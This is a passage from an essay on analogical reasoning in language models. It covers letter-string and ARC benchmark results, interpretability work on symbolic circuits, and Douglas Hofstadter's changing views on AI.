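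Later letter-string results come mostly from models that anyone can download and inspect. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) confirms that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 loses accuracy as the alphabet departs further from the usual one. But *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (May 2026), a review, still relies on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for its comparison with people on letter strings.

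Results on other kinds of analogy had begun to change earlier. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a test by Musker and colleagues that pairs mammals with one symbol and other animals with another. The solver has to notice this pattern and choose the symbol for a new animal. Claude 3 did as well as people, but two other models did not.

*Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) reports tests of two early reasoning models on written versions of visual pattern puzzles. On a sample of 100, OpenAI's o1 solved 88 per cent of the standard puzzles and 86 per cent of a version with a much wider range of values, while the smaller o3-mini solved 87 and 81 per cent. Both versions, like the letter strings, gave the models a clean description of the problem. In the paper's main experiment, the researchers also made the descriptions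 of the shapes uncertain, and o3-mini's accuracy fell to 17 per cent, close to guessing.

### ARC as a modern microdomain

The best evidence about newer systems comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second and apply the same change to a new grid. Like letter-string problems, the puzzles need only a few basic ideas, such as objects, counting and symmetry. But Hofstadter's group built Copycat for the group's own domain and judged the program's answers itself, whereas ARC's organisers keep some puzzles secret and test other people's systems on them.

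Scores on the ARC-AGI tests have risen quickly. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that the best system solved 3.0 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, the second version. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported a best score of 92.5 per cent. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, uses small games without instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People could solve all the games, but when the foundation released them in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

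The same model scored 99.9 per cent on the same day with a different harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. This harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long game. The foundation uses the lower score, 62.7 per cent, to compare the model with others. Since the model was the same, the 37-point difference came from the harness. Forbus and colleagues had faced a similar question about how much of a result to credit to a program and how much to the people who prepare its input.

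A high score on secret ARC puzzles is a kind of evidence that Copycat could never provide, because a single language model can attempt ARC, write essays and translate between languages, whereas Hofstadter's group needed a new program for each domain. However, developers can train their models on the public puzzles and similar ones, so a score may partly reflect training for this domain.

A model can solve a grid puzzle without finding the intended rule. If the rule is to keep the largest object, and that object is also the only red one, "keep the red squares" produces the same grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) examines the rules that people and models gave along with their answers to such puzzles. OpenAI's o3 produced about as many correct grids as people when given the puzzles as text, but about 27 per cent of its correct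 grids came with a wrong or unintended rule, compared with about 7 per cent for people. People's rules more often mentioned objects, while the models' rules more often described details of the grid.

These figures are for models that scored far lower on ARC than those of 2026. Newer models may find the intended rules more often, since a rule that works by accident is likely to fail on harder puzzles, but their scores alone don't establish this.

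### Looking for the mechanism inside

Hofstadter wanted to know what happens between seeing a puzzle and answering it. A language model's developers do not program those steps, so researchers have to find them afterwards by examining the network.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes such a search in small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Earlier work had suggested a three-stage circuit that turns the items in a prompt into abstract symbols, works out which symbol comes next, and finds the item that symbol stands for. To look for these stages in letter strings, the researchers used two prompts with the same starting letters, one in which the last letter changes to its successor and one in which the first changes to its predecessor. They copied the activity of one part of the network from the first run into the second. If the answer shifts towards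 the first rule, that part carries information about the rule.

Both models largely solved the successor problems after two examples but had more trouble with predecessors. On the predecessor problems, Gemma got the changed letter right only 23.6 per cent of the time after two examples, although it always copied the unchanged last letter. The difference may arise because people recite and write sequences forwards much more often than backwards.

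*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* gives a reason to be cautious about assuming that a model has one general concept of "next". If the model used the same concept for letter strings and for other lists, its internal activity on the two tasks should become gradually less similar as the alphabet was shuffled more. The researchers found no such gradual decline, though differences between the tasks might explain that. Copycat's designers gave its Slipnet a single node for "successor", but a network that gives the same answers may contain one mechanism for "next" or several that work in different situations.

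### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter had been wrong before about how machines would succeed, predicting in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would also have general intelligence. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov without it. Hofstadter went on to criticise GPT-2 and GPT-3 in public, but according to *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, an online post about his views, he had been expressing more serious worries in private since at least 2014.

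Hofstadter explained his new position to Kim in *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview from June 2023. When he began to study the mind, computers were so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program, and he thought it would take hundreds of years to make them even roughly as fluid as people. Now he thought they might soon be far more intelligent than people. Asked what he meant by soon, he said part of him thought five years, part of him thought 20, and part of him had no idea. He called it traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing."

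Part of his argument concerned meaning. In the 1960s he had written a program that put random words together into grammatical sentences. Its words meant nothing, he said, because they did not correspond to anything in the world. But he thought an observer should accept that a system's words have meaning if they match events consistently over a long time. Chatbots increasingly met this condition, although they still made absurd mistakes. ChatGPT had offered him a proof that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd, although n = 1 gives 4. If chatbots' words had meaning, he reasoned, there were ideas behind them, and therefore thinking and some degree of consciousness.

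He was applying much the same standard he had used in the 1990s to defend Copycat's "successor" symbol. The step from meaningful words to consciousness is harder to justify, because the same reasoning would make Copycat, with its 60 concepts, slightly conscious too.

Hofstadter was also surprised that such abilities could come from networks in which signals travel in only one direction. In Copycat, a discovery late in a run can change how the program describes letters it has already examined. He said he would never have expected anything deep from a system without such loops, and that the human mind might be less complex than he had thought. Signals do travel in only one direction while a language model produces a single word, but the model then adds that word to its input before producing the next, so its earlier output can affect everything that follows. A reasoning model can use this to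 try an approach, notice that it fails and start again, as Copycat does when it finds that z has no successor.

Hofstadter's forecast was wrong by a very wide margin, and his change of mind is good evidence of that. The change has less bearing on his account of human thought, because a machine may draw good analogies by a different method from people. He still distrusted what language models produce. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes his warning that it is "a deep mistake" to treat systems with no experience beyond text as reliable authorities on the world.

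Two years later Hofstadter told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that all of today's AI frightened him, not just ChatGPT. Around 1993 he had written an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether people should regard intelligent machines as their descendants. A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093, and in 2025 he was wondering whether to change it to 2033.
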